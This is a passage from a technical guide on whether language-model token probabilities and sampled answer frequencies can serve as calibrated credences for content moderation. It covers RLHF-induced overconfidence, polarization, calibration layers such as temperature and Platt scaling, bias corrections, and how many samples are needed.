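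One exception was replacing the last option with "none of the above", which lowered both accuracy and calibration because even the largest model chose it too rarely. A moderator who adds a similar "other" option to catch leaked probability may therefore get too low a probability for it.

In a quick extra experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that the letter probabilities of a model trained with RLHF seemed very badly calibrated, but that dividing all log-odds by 2.5 largely corrected them on three sets of questions. This is roughly what the worked example suggests. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the log-odds by between 4.6 and 6.0 at every starting point in the table, so a single divisor would undo most of the change. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a single divisor can't correct.

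The best-known evidence came a year later, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, the ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after. The base model and the RLHF model were equally accurate on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so post-training worsened calibration without improving average accuracy.

OpenAI computed the ECE of 0.074 over all four letters, not just the chosen one. This makes overconfidence look smaller, so the figure may seem more harmless than it is beside the ECEs of 0.4 and above for some of the small models discussed earlier. For example, a model that gives its top letter 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and is right 70% of the time, has an ECE of 0.27 on its chosen letters but about 0.135 over all four.

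*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported the same pattern in Llama-70B, where RLHF generally worsened both the ECE and the AUROC of the model's log-probabilities. The worse AUROC suggests that RLHF did more than stretch the scores, since stretching alone would not change their order.

Developers have since stopped publishing such comparisons. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Evidence of how current training affects token probabilities therefore comes mainly from outside tests of open-weight models.

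### Polarization

Müller and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, an experiment on answer letters with up to 20 models and four datasets (MMLU, ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions). They used the prompt that gave the highest average option mass and added constrained decoding, so the results concern only how the models divided probability among A, B, C and D. For reasoning models, they read the letter probabilities after the reasoning.

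Token probabilities were least reliable on the questions that took the most work, with a substantially higher ECE on GSM8K and GPQA than on the mostly factual MMLU. In most model families, instruction-tuned models had a higher ECE. The plots show that many of these models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question. Müller and colleagues call this polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence. An overconfident model might give 0.80 to answers that are right 60% of the time and 0.95 to answers that are right 80% of the time. Those probabilities are too high, but the moderator can still use them to decide which answers to check first. A polarized model gives about 0.99 to both groups, so the moderator can't use its probabilities to tell them apart.

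They then argue that a polarized model has lost all the information that could separate its good answers from its bad ones. The plots alone don't prove this, because scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 fall into the same bin even though their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. In the $\beta$ = 0.1 column of the table above, scores that close together still rank the answers perfectly. Müller and colleagues report AUROC, which would detect such a ranking, but they chose not to judge the methods by it.

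Mistral's instruction-tuned models were the only ones that did not polarize in this way. Their later training seems a likelier explanation than anything special about Mistral's base models, since the DPO model that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be miscalibrated also started from a Mistral base model.

Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning, and their probability concentrated on one letter. The DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3 weighed several options, and their probabilities stayed spread out. They were calibrated about as well as base models or better, but their reasoning was much longer.

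Some collapse is to be expected whenever the evaluator reads a letter after the reasoning. By then the text may already say "so the answer is B", and the next token only has to copy it. The probability of B for the question as a whole is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid x)\,P(B \mid x, s)$$

Here $s$ stands for one possible chain of reasoning. If 70 of 100 chains conclude B and 30 conclude C, and the model assigns 0.99 to whichever answer the chain reached, then any single chain yields 0.99 for either B or C, but the average for B is close to 0.70. Nakkiran and colleagues estimated this average by sampling many chains, whereas Müller and colleagues read the letter's probability after only one. The same model could therefore show both the underconfidence in the first study and the collapse in the second.

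### How far the evidence goes

Müller and colleagues state that their study is observational. The developers haven't disclosed how they trained these models, and nobody varied one stage of training while holding the rest fixed. The study also has few direct comparisons for the number of models it covers. With Gemma's base model left out, five pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart remain. Two are from Mistral, the exception, and the other three are from Meta and Qwen.

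The pattern among reasoning models is weaker still. Müller and colleagues observe that the two groups divide by provider and suggest that the training pipeline explains the split. But they tested only six reasoning models from four providers, and two of those providers contributed one model each. Magistral's result is also doubtful, because they had to cut its reasoning short. The two DeepSeek models are smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 by training them to imitate its text. Imitation uses prediction loss, so Nakkiran and colleagues' theory may explain why these two kept their probabilities spread out. This explanation remains a guess until someone compares a distilled model with one trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point.

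The case that reward-based training can damage calibration is nonetheless strong. The mathematics gives a reason to expect the damage, several groups have found it in different models, and in the Mistral-7B lineage it appeared at the preference-training stage. The size of the damage still has to be measured in each model, as Mistral's instruction-tuned models show.

### A smaller leak can hide a worse credence

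With Müller and colleagues' prompt, instruction-tuned models leaked almost no probability outside the answer options, while base models leaked most of theirs. An evaluator who picked the model with the most probability on the options would therefore pick an instruction-tuned one, even though in most model families the base model's split between the answer letters was more informative.

The same formula can produce both effects. Suppose the developer trains the moderator's model further, with $\beta = 0.1$ and invented rewards of 0.7 for replies that open with No, 0.5 for replies that open with Yes, and 0 for all other replies. The first-token probabilities change as follows.

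| Reply opens with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.043 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.955 |
| Anything else | 0.60 | 0.002 |

Almost no probability now leaks outside Yes and No, so the bounds on the credence in Yes have narrowed from 0.10–0.70 to 0.043–0.045. The new bounds correctly describe what the trained model would write, but its answers reflect the evidence less well. Before the extra training, reading the replies to the end gave a credence of 0.60 that the message was harmful, mostly from replies that opened with neither Yes nor No. The training made those replies rare and moved nearly all their probability to No, because a bare No received slightly more reward than a bare Yes.

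The moderator can check whether the split between Yes and No is informative by plotting the renormalized credences for a few hundred messages she has already labelled. If nearly all the credences are below 0.01 or above 0.99, moving her removal threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 will change almost no decisions. She can then use the labels to measure how often the messages at each extreme are harmful.

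## Can a calibration layer repair the credence?

The moderator can also use her labelled messages to fit a calibration layer, which can correct overconfidence or a consistent bias toward one label. She can't use it to work out what the leaked 0.60 contained, and it often fails when the questions, the prompt or the share of harmful messages changes.

### What the layer computes

With two options, the input is the log-odds $z = \ln(p_{\text{Yes}}/p_{\text{No}})$. For the moderator's message this is ln(0.10/0.30), or −1.10. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns log-odds back into a probability.

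Temperature scaling has one fitted number, $T$:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{Yes}} = \sigma(z/T)$$

Platt scaling has two, a slope and an offset:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{Yes}} = \sigma(\alpha z + \beta)$$

Per-option bias correction adds a separate offset $b_i$ to each option's logit $x_i$:

$$\hat{c}_i = \frac{e^{x_i + b_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{options}} e^{x_j + b_j}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every credence towards 0.5, while an offset pushes every credence towards the same option. With two options, per-option correction is Platt scaling with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = b_{\text{Yes}} - b_{\text{No}}$.

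The usual way to fit these numbers is to minimize the average log loss on labelled examples. The log loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the credence in the right answer. Suppose a model gives every verdict a credence of 0.99 and is right 85% of the time. Its average log loss is 0.70, slightly worse than the 0.69 for answering 50/50 every time. The best temperature is 2.65, which turns every 0.99 into 0.85 and lowers the loss to 0.42. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fits a Platt layer to 500 question-and-answer pairs, with the difference between the logits of "True" and "False" as $z$.

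A fitted temperature can change a credence a great deal. The temperatures that *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) fitted to six general-purpose models acting as content moderators ranged from 2.7 to 9. A renormalized credence of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.60. Dividing by 2.7 gives 1.70, or a credence of 0.85, and dividing by 9 gives 0.51, or a credence of 0.62. Both leave the verdict unchanged at a threshold of 0.5, but a rule that removes messages above 0.9 would no longer remove this message. For the rule to remove it, the uncorrected score would have to be above about 0.997 at a temperature of 2.7, and the uncorrected odds would have to be above about 387 million to one at a temperature of 9.

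### Why a temperature cannot reach the leaked mass

The moderator could apply the temperature to the whole vocabulary and then renormalize over Yes and No, or renormalize first and apply the temperature afterwards. With single-token options, the order makes no difference. Let $Z_T$ be the sum of $e^{x/T}$ over the whole vocabulary and $q_i$ the renormalized probability at temperature 1. Then

$$\frac{e^{x_i/T}/Z_T}{\sum_{j \in \text{options}} e^{x_j/T}/Z_T} = \frac{e^{x_i/T}}{\sum_{j \in \text{options}} e^{x_j/T}} = \frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_{j \in \text{options}} q_j^{1/T}}$$

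$Z_T$ cancels, just as $Z$ did in constrained decoding, so only the ratios between options remain. At a temperature of 2, the moderator's message gets 0.37 for Yes, the same as a message with 0.25 on Yes, 0.75 on No and no leak. Following the leaked replies to their end gave 0.60, but no positive temperature can raise a two-option credence of 0.25 above 0.5.

Platt scaling can move a credence across 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, an offset of 1.50 would move the message from 0.25 to 0.60. But it would also move the message with no leak to 0.60, although nothing about that message justifies the change. If leaked replies lean towards Yes across the moderator's messages, the offset corrects for the average lean but not for the differences between messages.

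The order does matter when an option has several spellings. Suppose the 0.10 on Yes consists of 0.06 on "Yes" and 0.04 on "yes". Applying a temperature of 2 to each token and then adding the spellings gives 0.45 for Yes, whereas adding them first gives 0.37. Multi-token options cause a similar problem, because applying a temperature at each token introduces a different vocabulary-wide sum at each position. The simplest approach is to compute each option's total probability first, then rescale the log-odds of the totals.

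### Correcting a preference for certain labels

Some models favour "No" or the letter A whatever the question, and a temperature does nothing about that. Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration for this problem in 2021. It is the origin of the content-free inputs that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use. The method treats any departure from equal probabilities on such an input as bias, and divides each option's probability by its probability there:

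$$\hat{c}_i \propto \frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(x_\varnothing)}$$

If the moderator's model assigns "N/A" renormalized probabilities of 0.20 for Yes and 0.80 for No, the correction raises the probability of Yes for her message from 0.25 to 0.57. The correction's main attraction is that it needs no labels. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) notes that moderators may have no labelled validation set.

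The assumption behind this correction is doubtful for moderation, though. "N/A" is a harmless message, so a model should answer No, but the correction treats that answer as bias.

Labels that span several tokens cause a different failure. A long label has a tiny probability on the empty input, so dividing by that probability inflates the label's score. Across eight datasets, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that contextual calibration cut Llama 3.1 8B's average macro-F1 from 54.2 to 15.4. Their length-normalized version raised it to 63.5 and had the lowest ECE of the five methods they compared on that model.

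Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, estimate the bias from real questions instead. They take about 100 questions with equal numbers of each right answer, average each option's log-probability over them, and subtract that average from the option's log-probability on every new question:

$$s_i(x) = \ln p_i(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln p_i(x_k)$$

The labels serve only to balance the sample. Batch calibration, an older, related method, subtracts averages over an unlabelled batch. This is risky when the classes are uneven. If 5% of messages are harmful, the model should lean towards No on average, and batch calibration would remove that lean.

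Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families. The largest gain in their comparison of methods was on yes-or-no reading questions, where the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59.0% to 87.9%. On four groups of MMLU subjects, the same model's accuracy changed by less than one point, while contextual calibration lowered it by 9.5 to 14 points.

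They measured accuracy and label bias but not expected calibration error (ECE), so the results don't show that the corrected scores work as credences. Subtracting an offset doesn't shrink log-odds that are too large, so an overconfident model also needs temperature scaling.

The older methods are unreliable even as corrections for label bias. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), contextual calibration repaired 10 of 19 collapsed cases in two ordinary language models. In three diffusion models, which don't have to generate text from left to right, it repaired 6 of 26. The PMI correction repaired only 4 of all 45 cases.

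### Correcting overconfidence

Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the RLHF model's calibration with the same temperature, 2.5, on all three sets of questions. This raised the hope that each model needs only one temperature.

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that RLHF distorts calibration by varying amounts, so they trained a small add-on that predicts a separate temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

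Xiao and colleagues changed the model itself through calibration-aware fine-tuning, which continues training an aligned model on 3,000 exam questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and a medical benchmark, with log loss on the correct letter. They also designed a term that penalizes calibration error directly, but leaving it out gave similar results. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory suggests this is because log loss already rewards calibration. The table gives the ECE of the chosen letter on 2,000 test questions from the same sources, with probabilities renormalized over A to D.

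| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Accuracy also rose by one to four points. When Xiao and colleagues trained on the calibration term alone, the ECE fell almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, which is chance level.

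A follow-up casts doubt on how robust the fine-tuning result is. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the method on the same four models and got an in-domain ECE of about 0.24 on each. Four of the paper's five authors had also worked on the original. The rerun used a somewhat different mix of questions and different training settings, and it raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points, far more than the original had. Xiao and colleagues had warned that a model fine-tuned too far for accuracy can no longer be perfectly calibrated, and the rerun may have passed that point. An evaluator who uses this method should therefore measure the ECE during training.

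Jin and colleagues propose a bilevel method that alternates between two linked problems. The lower one fine-tunes the model on labelled answers while every token's logit has its own multiplier and offset. The upper one, which uses no labels, adjusts those multipliers and offsets to make predictions on held-out inputs as spread out as possible, provided the model still does well on the lower problem. The method assumes the model is overconfident, so it would make an underconfident model even less confident.

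Their experiment is also the clearest test of whether a fitted temperature transfers. They fitted one temperature on exam questions and another on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with written replies, then tested both on questions from four exam benchmarks. The bilevel method in the table was also trained on Alpaca.

| Model | Before | Temperature from exam questions | Temperature from Alpaca | Bilevel method from Alpaca |
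|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

The temperature from Alpaca was worse than no correction for two of the four models. The bilevel method improved all four, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and its results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs. When both methods could use exam questions, plain temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the bilevel method on every model, and it can't reduce accuracy. The moderator has labels from her own task, so a single temperature is the sensible first thing to try.

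### When the task changes

Moving from Alpaca to exam questions changes both the subject and the answer format, from free text to a single letter. Xiao and colleagues kept the format fixed by applying the temperatures fitted on their exam questions to ARC-Challenge, which also has lettered options. The ECE fell on all four models, for example from 0.121 to 0.068 for Llama. Together, the two experiments suggest that a temperature transfers better to a new topic than to a new answer format, although ARC-Challenge is not very far in topic from the exam questions.

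Corrections for label preference transfer less well. Bhatt and Ivanova applied offsets from one setting to another and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain. Transfers to another dataset succeeded in 22% of 912 pairs. Transfers to another model of the same family, or to another prompt format, succeeded in about 10%. So if the moderator rewords her prompt, she should refit her offsets.

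A change in the share of harmful messages can do damage even when the model and prompt stay the same. Suppose she fits a layer on a sample in which half the messages are harmful, then uses it on a platform where 5% are. If harmful messages look the same in both places, and harmless ones do too, Bayes' rule gives the adjustment. With $\pi$ as the share of harmful messages,

$$\text{log-odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{log-odds}_{\text{old}} + \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

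A credence of 0.85 from the balanced sample becomes 0.23 on the platform. The layer was calibrated on its own sample, but more than three quarters of the platform messages that it scores at 0.85 would be harmless. A balanced sample is convenient for fitting because it contains enough harmful messages, but the moderator then has to adjust the credences for the true share of harmful messages.

### What rescaling cannot add

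Because a temperature leaves the ranking of two-option credences unchanged, the moderator would send the same messages to a human reviewer first.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can slightly change how questions rank by their top probability. Suppose one question has 0.61 on its top letter and 0.13 on each of three others, while another has 0.60 on one letter and 0.40 on a second. A temperature of 2 lowers the first question's top probability to 0.42 and the second's to 0.55, which reverses their order. The reversal results from how the remaining probability was spread over the other letters, and the temperature adds no evidence about either question.

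Rescaling helps least with polarized scores. When every verdict has a score of 0.99, as in the example above, the fitted temperature brings the ECE to zero by moving every score to 0.85, which still doesn't separate the correct verdicts from the incorrect ones.

Müller and colleagues argue that no temperature can repair real polarized models either, because noise dominates the differences among very large logit gaps. That is plausible, but they didn't test it with a temperature sweep. If some of those differences track correctness, a calibration layer can still use them, provided the evaluator saves the log-probabilities before the scores are rounded to 1.

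### Could the layer use option mass as an input?

None of these layers takes the leak into account, but one could. The simplest version adds the leaked mass $L$ to Platt scaling:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{Yes}} = \sigma(\alpha z + \beta + \gamma L)$$

If leaked replies tend to conclude that a message is harmful, fitting would make $\gamma$ positive. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and an invented $\gamma$ of 2.5, the moderator's message moves from 0.25 to 0.60, while a message with the same ratio of Yes to No but no leak stays at 0.25. Ordinary Platt scaling would give both messages the same credence.

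No published study appears to have tested a layer of this kind. The calibrator in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) has a fairly similar design. Its five inputs include the two highest class probabilities and whether the model got the previous example right, but not option mass.

An option's raw probability is its renormalized probability multiplied by the option mass, so using raw probabilities as confidence scores already lets the leak lower confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that normalized confidence had a higher AUROC than raw confidence on every model and task, by up to 33.1% on classification, so multiplying by the option mass made the ranking worse. This is indirect evidence about a fitted $\gamma$, which could do better because it can be small, or can shift the credence towards Yes instead of lowering both options equally.

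It would probably be fragile, though. Müller and colleagues found that option mass depends heavily on how a prompt is worded, so a $\gamma$ fitted with one prompt could mislead with another. The moderator could test this on her own labelled messages by fitting the layer with and without $L$ and comparing the log loss on held-out messages. If $L$ doesn't lower that loss, she should leave it out and check which answers the leaked replies eventually reach.

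## Do repeated samples give a better credence?

Counting how often a model gives each answer across repeated samples recovers most of the leaked probability, because each reply is generated in full and an answer still counts if other words come before it. This method also doesn't require access to token probabilities. But a precise estimate takes many samples, the frequencies depend on the sampling temperature, and the model can give the same wrong answer every time.

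### The procedure

1. Fix the prompt, the temperature and the length limit. At temperature 1, the frequencies approach the model's own probabilities of reaching each option. Developers often recommend other settings. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, followed such recommendations for two of their three models. They used temperature 0.6 and let the software draw only from the likeliest tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Both settings tend to make replies more alike.
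2. Generate $n$ complete replies, each from a fresh start, and label them as when diagnosing a leak: with an option, "refused" or "none".
3. Count the labels, and report the counts together with the settings.

This is how the moderator got 0.55 from her 20 replies. A reply that opens with "I think" counts towards whatever verdict it reaches.

### What the mapping can get wrong

Suppose the mapper records 5% of Yes replies as No and 5% of No replies as Yes. A true Yes share of 0.60 then becomes 0.59, but a true share of 0.01 becomes 0.059, almost six times the true value. An evaluator who cares about rare answers should therefore read the replies mapped to those answers herself.

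Müller and colleagues checked their mapping by having three models judge the same 10,000 replies. All three agreed on 97.74% of them. This is reassuring but doesn't measure accuracy, since the judges could share mistakes, and one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, had also written the replies. Open questions are harder to map than Yes/No questions. A mapper that treats "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" as two answers makes the model look less certain than it is, and one that merges different answers makes it look more certain.

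The way replies without a verdict are counted also affects the estimate. Suppose a reasoning model answers B in six of ten replies and runs out of tokens in the other four. Dropping the four gives B a frequency of 1.0, based on only six replies, and makes the same assumption as renormalizing. Keeping them in the total gives 0.6. The right value lies between the two, and 1.0 is probably too high because models tend to run out of tokens on questions they find hard.

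### Averaging over chains of reasoning

Repeated sampling matters most for reasoning models, because an answer letter's probability after one chain of reasoning mostly reflects that chain. The share of independent chains that end in each option estimates that option's probability averaged over all the chains the model might write.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call the effect of a single chain "implicit answer conditioning". In one example, a model must give a length in inches from a picture. The right answer is 2. The model says 3 with or without reasoning, but its probability for 3 rises steeply as the reasoning converges on that answer. Across four models that read both images and text, reasoning generally made answer-token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, even where it raised accuracy. Agreement among ten sampled answers stayed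 reliable and often improved.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for text-only forecasting. The study used a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events, and compared the probability of its leading answer when it had to reply immediately with the probability after a chain of reasoning. Reasoning raised the leading answer's probability for 67% of questions but raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model switched to the correct answer after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

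Each sample has to include its own reasoning, because drawing more answers after the same chain of thought doesn't help. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) repeatedly samples answers at successive points along one chain and describes the model becoming fully confident in a single answer.

Averaging the confidence of each reply in its own answer doesn't help either. As Welch and colleagues note, the replies could all give different answers and each still have a high token probability. The evaluator has to follow the same option across replies. If she can read the letter probabilities, she can average the probability of B over all replies, including those that conclude C. This average is never noisier than counting how often the replies choose B, but it is barely less noisy when every reply puts 0.99 on one letter.

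In Sarfati and colleagues' tests, sampling reasoning chains took 50 to 70 times as much compute as forcing an answer before any reasoning. But the forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on only 67% of their main test questions, so its probability is not a reliable substitute for the average over chains.

### How many replies are enough?

If the model's true probability of ending in Yes is $p$, the share of Yes among $n$ independent replies has a standard error of

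$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An answer that never appears in $n$ replies may still have a nonzero probability $p$. The chance of missing it in every reply is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound with 95% confidence. For larger samples, the bound is roughly $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3.

| Replies | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Upper bound for an answer that never appeared |
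|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3% |
| 300 | 0.03 | 1% |

A model that answers No ten times in a row could still have a 25% chance of answering Yes each time. Ruling out a Yes rate above 1% takes about 300 replies, all of them No. On GPQA, the reasoning models in Müller and colleagues' benchmark wrote an average of 4,194 tokens per reply, so 300 replies for one judgment would take about 1.3 million tokens.

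The moderator needs fewer samples if she combines them with token probabilities. Suppose the true credence is 0.60 and she wants her estimate to be two standard errors above her threshold of 0.5. By counting replies alone, she would need 96. But the token probabilities already show that 0.10 of the mass opens with Yes and 0.30 with No, so she only has to sample the 0.60 that leaked to other openings. If five in six of those leaked replies end in Yes, she needs 20 of them. She can collect them by barring Yes and No as first tokens, if her software allows it. This method fails if many replies open with "No" but mean something else.

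Small samples also exaggerate the leading answer's share. If a model is evenly split between two answers, ten replies usually won't contain exactly five of each. An evaluator who always reports the share of the more frequent answer will therefore get 62% on average, although the true value is 50%. Reporting the share of a fixed option, such as Yes, avoids this bias.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of replies from 5 to 25 for one Llama model. Calibration improved with more replies, but the gains began to level off after about ten. Ten replies can be enough for calibration across a large set of questions, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel within each bin, but this doesn't reduce the error on the one message the moderator has to judge.

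Another approach uses less compute by not measuring each question precisely. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats each extra reply as one yes-or-no observation of whether the reply agrees with the model's first answer, and pools these observations over many questions to learn how a simple confidence score relates to expected agreement. The method needs no labelled answers, but it estimates agreement, which according to the paper is not itself the probability of being correct.

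### Are the frequencies calibrated?

Müller and colleagues ran the largest comparison, on 685,000 long replies from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They drew ten replies to each prompt and applied four confidence methods to the same replies.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized estimate | The model states a probability that its answer is right | Mostly a few high values, largely unrelated to accuracy |
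| P(True) | The model judges its answer true or false, and the evaluator reads the probability of "true" | Often near 1 whatever the answer |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Multiplies a confidence for each token in the reply | Near 0 for long replies |
| Answer consistency | Counts how many sampled replies agree | Well calibrated |

They define answer consistency for reply $i$ as the share of the other replies that reach the same answer $y_i$:

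$$\text{AC}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_i]$$

If seven of ten replies say Yes, each of those seven scores 6/9, or 0.67. (The paper also lists the possible scores as tenths from 0.1 to 1.0, which would mean that each reply counts itself. The difference is small, except for a reply that no other reply agrees with.)

On multiple-choice questions, the model judged each option as correct or incorrect in a separate prompt instead of choosing among A, B, C and D, and the score measured agreement on that judgment. This resembles the moderator's Yes/No question, so the result is encouraging for her. But separate judgments may not sum to 1, as a credence over four options must. If 90% of replies accept A and 40% accept B, those two alone sum to 1.3.

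One of the paper's summary measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, is also weak evidence of good calibration. A method whose answers were right exactly half as often as its confidence implied would still score a perfect 1. The evidence for good calibration has to come from the paper's calibration plots and ECE.

Other work is less favourable. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning often breaks the calibration of sampled answers. Lamb and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, which earlier work had used. Calibration was poor on two sets of trivia and search questions that the models had to answer from memory, but already good on questions about a passage in the prompt.

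Differences in task and scoring may explain part of the conflict. Müller and colleagues scored every reply, mostly on yes-or-no judgments that the model reached through reasoning, while the other two groups scored only the leading answer to open questions. Scoring the same replies both ways would show how much the scoring method matters. Until then, sampling looks like the best starting point for a reasoning model, but the moderator still has to check the frequencies against her labelled messages.

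If the frequencies are too extreme, she can pass them through a calibration layer. A frequency of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so she should first add one imaginary reply for each option. With two options, this turns ten out of ten into 11/12, or 0.92.

### The temperature changes the answer

Sarfati and colleagues varied the temperature of an 8-billion-parameter forecaster from 0.2 to 2.0 and drew ten replies to each of 296 questions at every setting. As the temperature rose to about 1.6, the average share of the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while the accuracy of single replies stayed near 37% throughout. The most common answer is probably right somewhat more often than a single reply, but its accuracy is unlikely to match its share at both ends of that range. An evaluator could therefore make this model look overconfident or underconfident just by changing the temperature.

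Lamb and colleagues instead fitted the temperature to reference answers on a calibration set, then sampled at that value. This improved calibration on the two sets of questions that relied on memory, and generally improved ranking too. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen-2.5-7B when they ranked questions by how widely the ten replies spread over different answers.

| Questions | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Fitted temperature |
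|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.766 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | 0.749 | 0.693 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD (answer in a passage) | 0.666 | 0.569 | 0.780 |

Temperature scaling after the fact can't change the ranking of two-option credences. The sampling temperature can, because it changes which replies the model writes.

Lowering the temperature can even change which answer gets the higher credence. At temperature 0.5, the software squares each token's probability and rescales. Suppose every leaked opening in the moderator's example leads to Yes five times in six, and that the lower temperature affects only the first token. If the whole leaked 0.60 sits on "This", squaring increases that token's share, and the credence in Yes rises from 0.60 to 0.67. If the 0.60 is spread over 12 openings with 0.05 each, squaring shrinks each of them far more than the 0.30 on No, and the credence in Yes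 drops to 0.27. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) notes that temperature preserves the ranking of tokens at every position. The ranking of final answers can still change, as it does here, when many openings lead to the same answer.

Models produce nonsense when the temperature is high enough. In that paper's tests, the share of valid outputs stayed at its usual level for most models up to a temperature of 1.5 and fell beyond that. For some models, including GPT-OSS-20B, it had already begun to fall by 1.5.

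The best temperature also depends on the purpose and the sample size. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that the temperature that made the majority answer most accurate was often near 1 with many replies and lower with fewer. That temperature is useful for someone who only wants the answer, but a moderator who wants the model's own frequencies should start at 1 and treat any other value as part of the calibration, refitting it when the model or task changes.

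### Several wordings of the question

All the replies to one prompt share its wording. Suppose the moderator could phrase her question in many equally good ways, and the model's true frequency of Yes varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.10 around an average of 0.60. A hundred replies to one wording would estimate that average with a standard error of about 0.11, nearly all of it due to the choice of wording. Splitting the hundred replies evenly across ten wordings would reduce the standard error to about 0.06.

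The effect of wording varies in practice. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had models judge how confident experts were in statements about the climate, a task with a fixed set of answers. Changing the prompt's wording left the results largely unchanged. But results can be stable over a whole dataset while changing on individual statements, and Smolin and Wilder found by rewording requests that any single way of asking is noisy. A quick check is to put a few dozen messages through three or four wordings and compare the frequencies. Averaging over wordings reduces dependence on one phrasing, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes under all of them.

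### Errors that every sample shares

The standard error measures how far the observed frequency may lie from the model's long-run frequency, but not how far that long-run frequency lies from the truth. If the model misreads a slang word in the message, it can make the same mistake in all 300 replies.

Müller and colleagues list three conditions that undermine answer consistency. The first is such shared errors. Another is questions with several valid readings, where samples disagree because the question is ambiguous rather than because the model is uncertain. The last is mistakes in mapping replies to answers. They conclude that none of the three was systematic on their exam and arithmetic questions.

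*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) counts a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 sampled replies all agree with the model's reply at temperature 0. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Sampling may therefore miss a greater proportion of the mistakes that more capable models make.

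They then tested whether the spread of sampled answers could separate errors from correct answers. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54, about chance or worse, for self-consistent errors. This follows almost directly from the definition, since unanimous wrong answers have no spread. The more important finding is that self-consistent errors remain common in large models.

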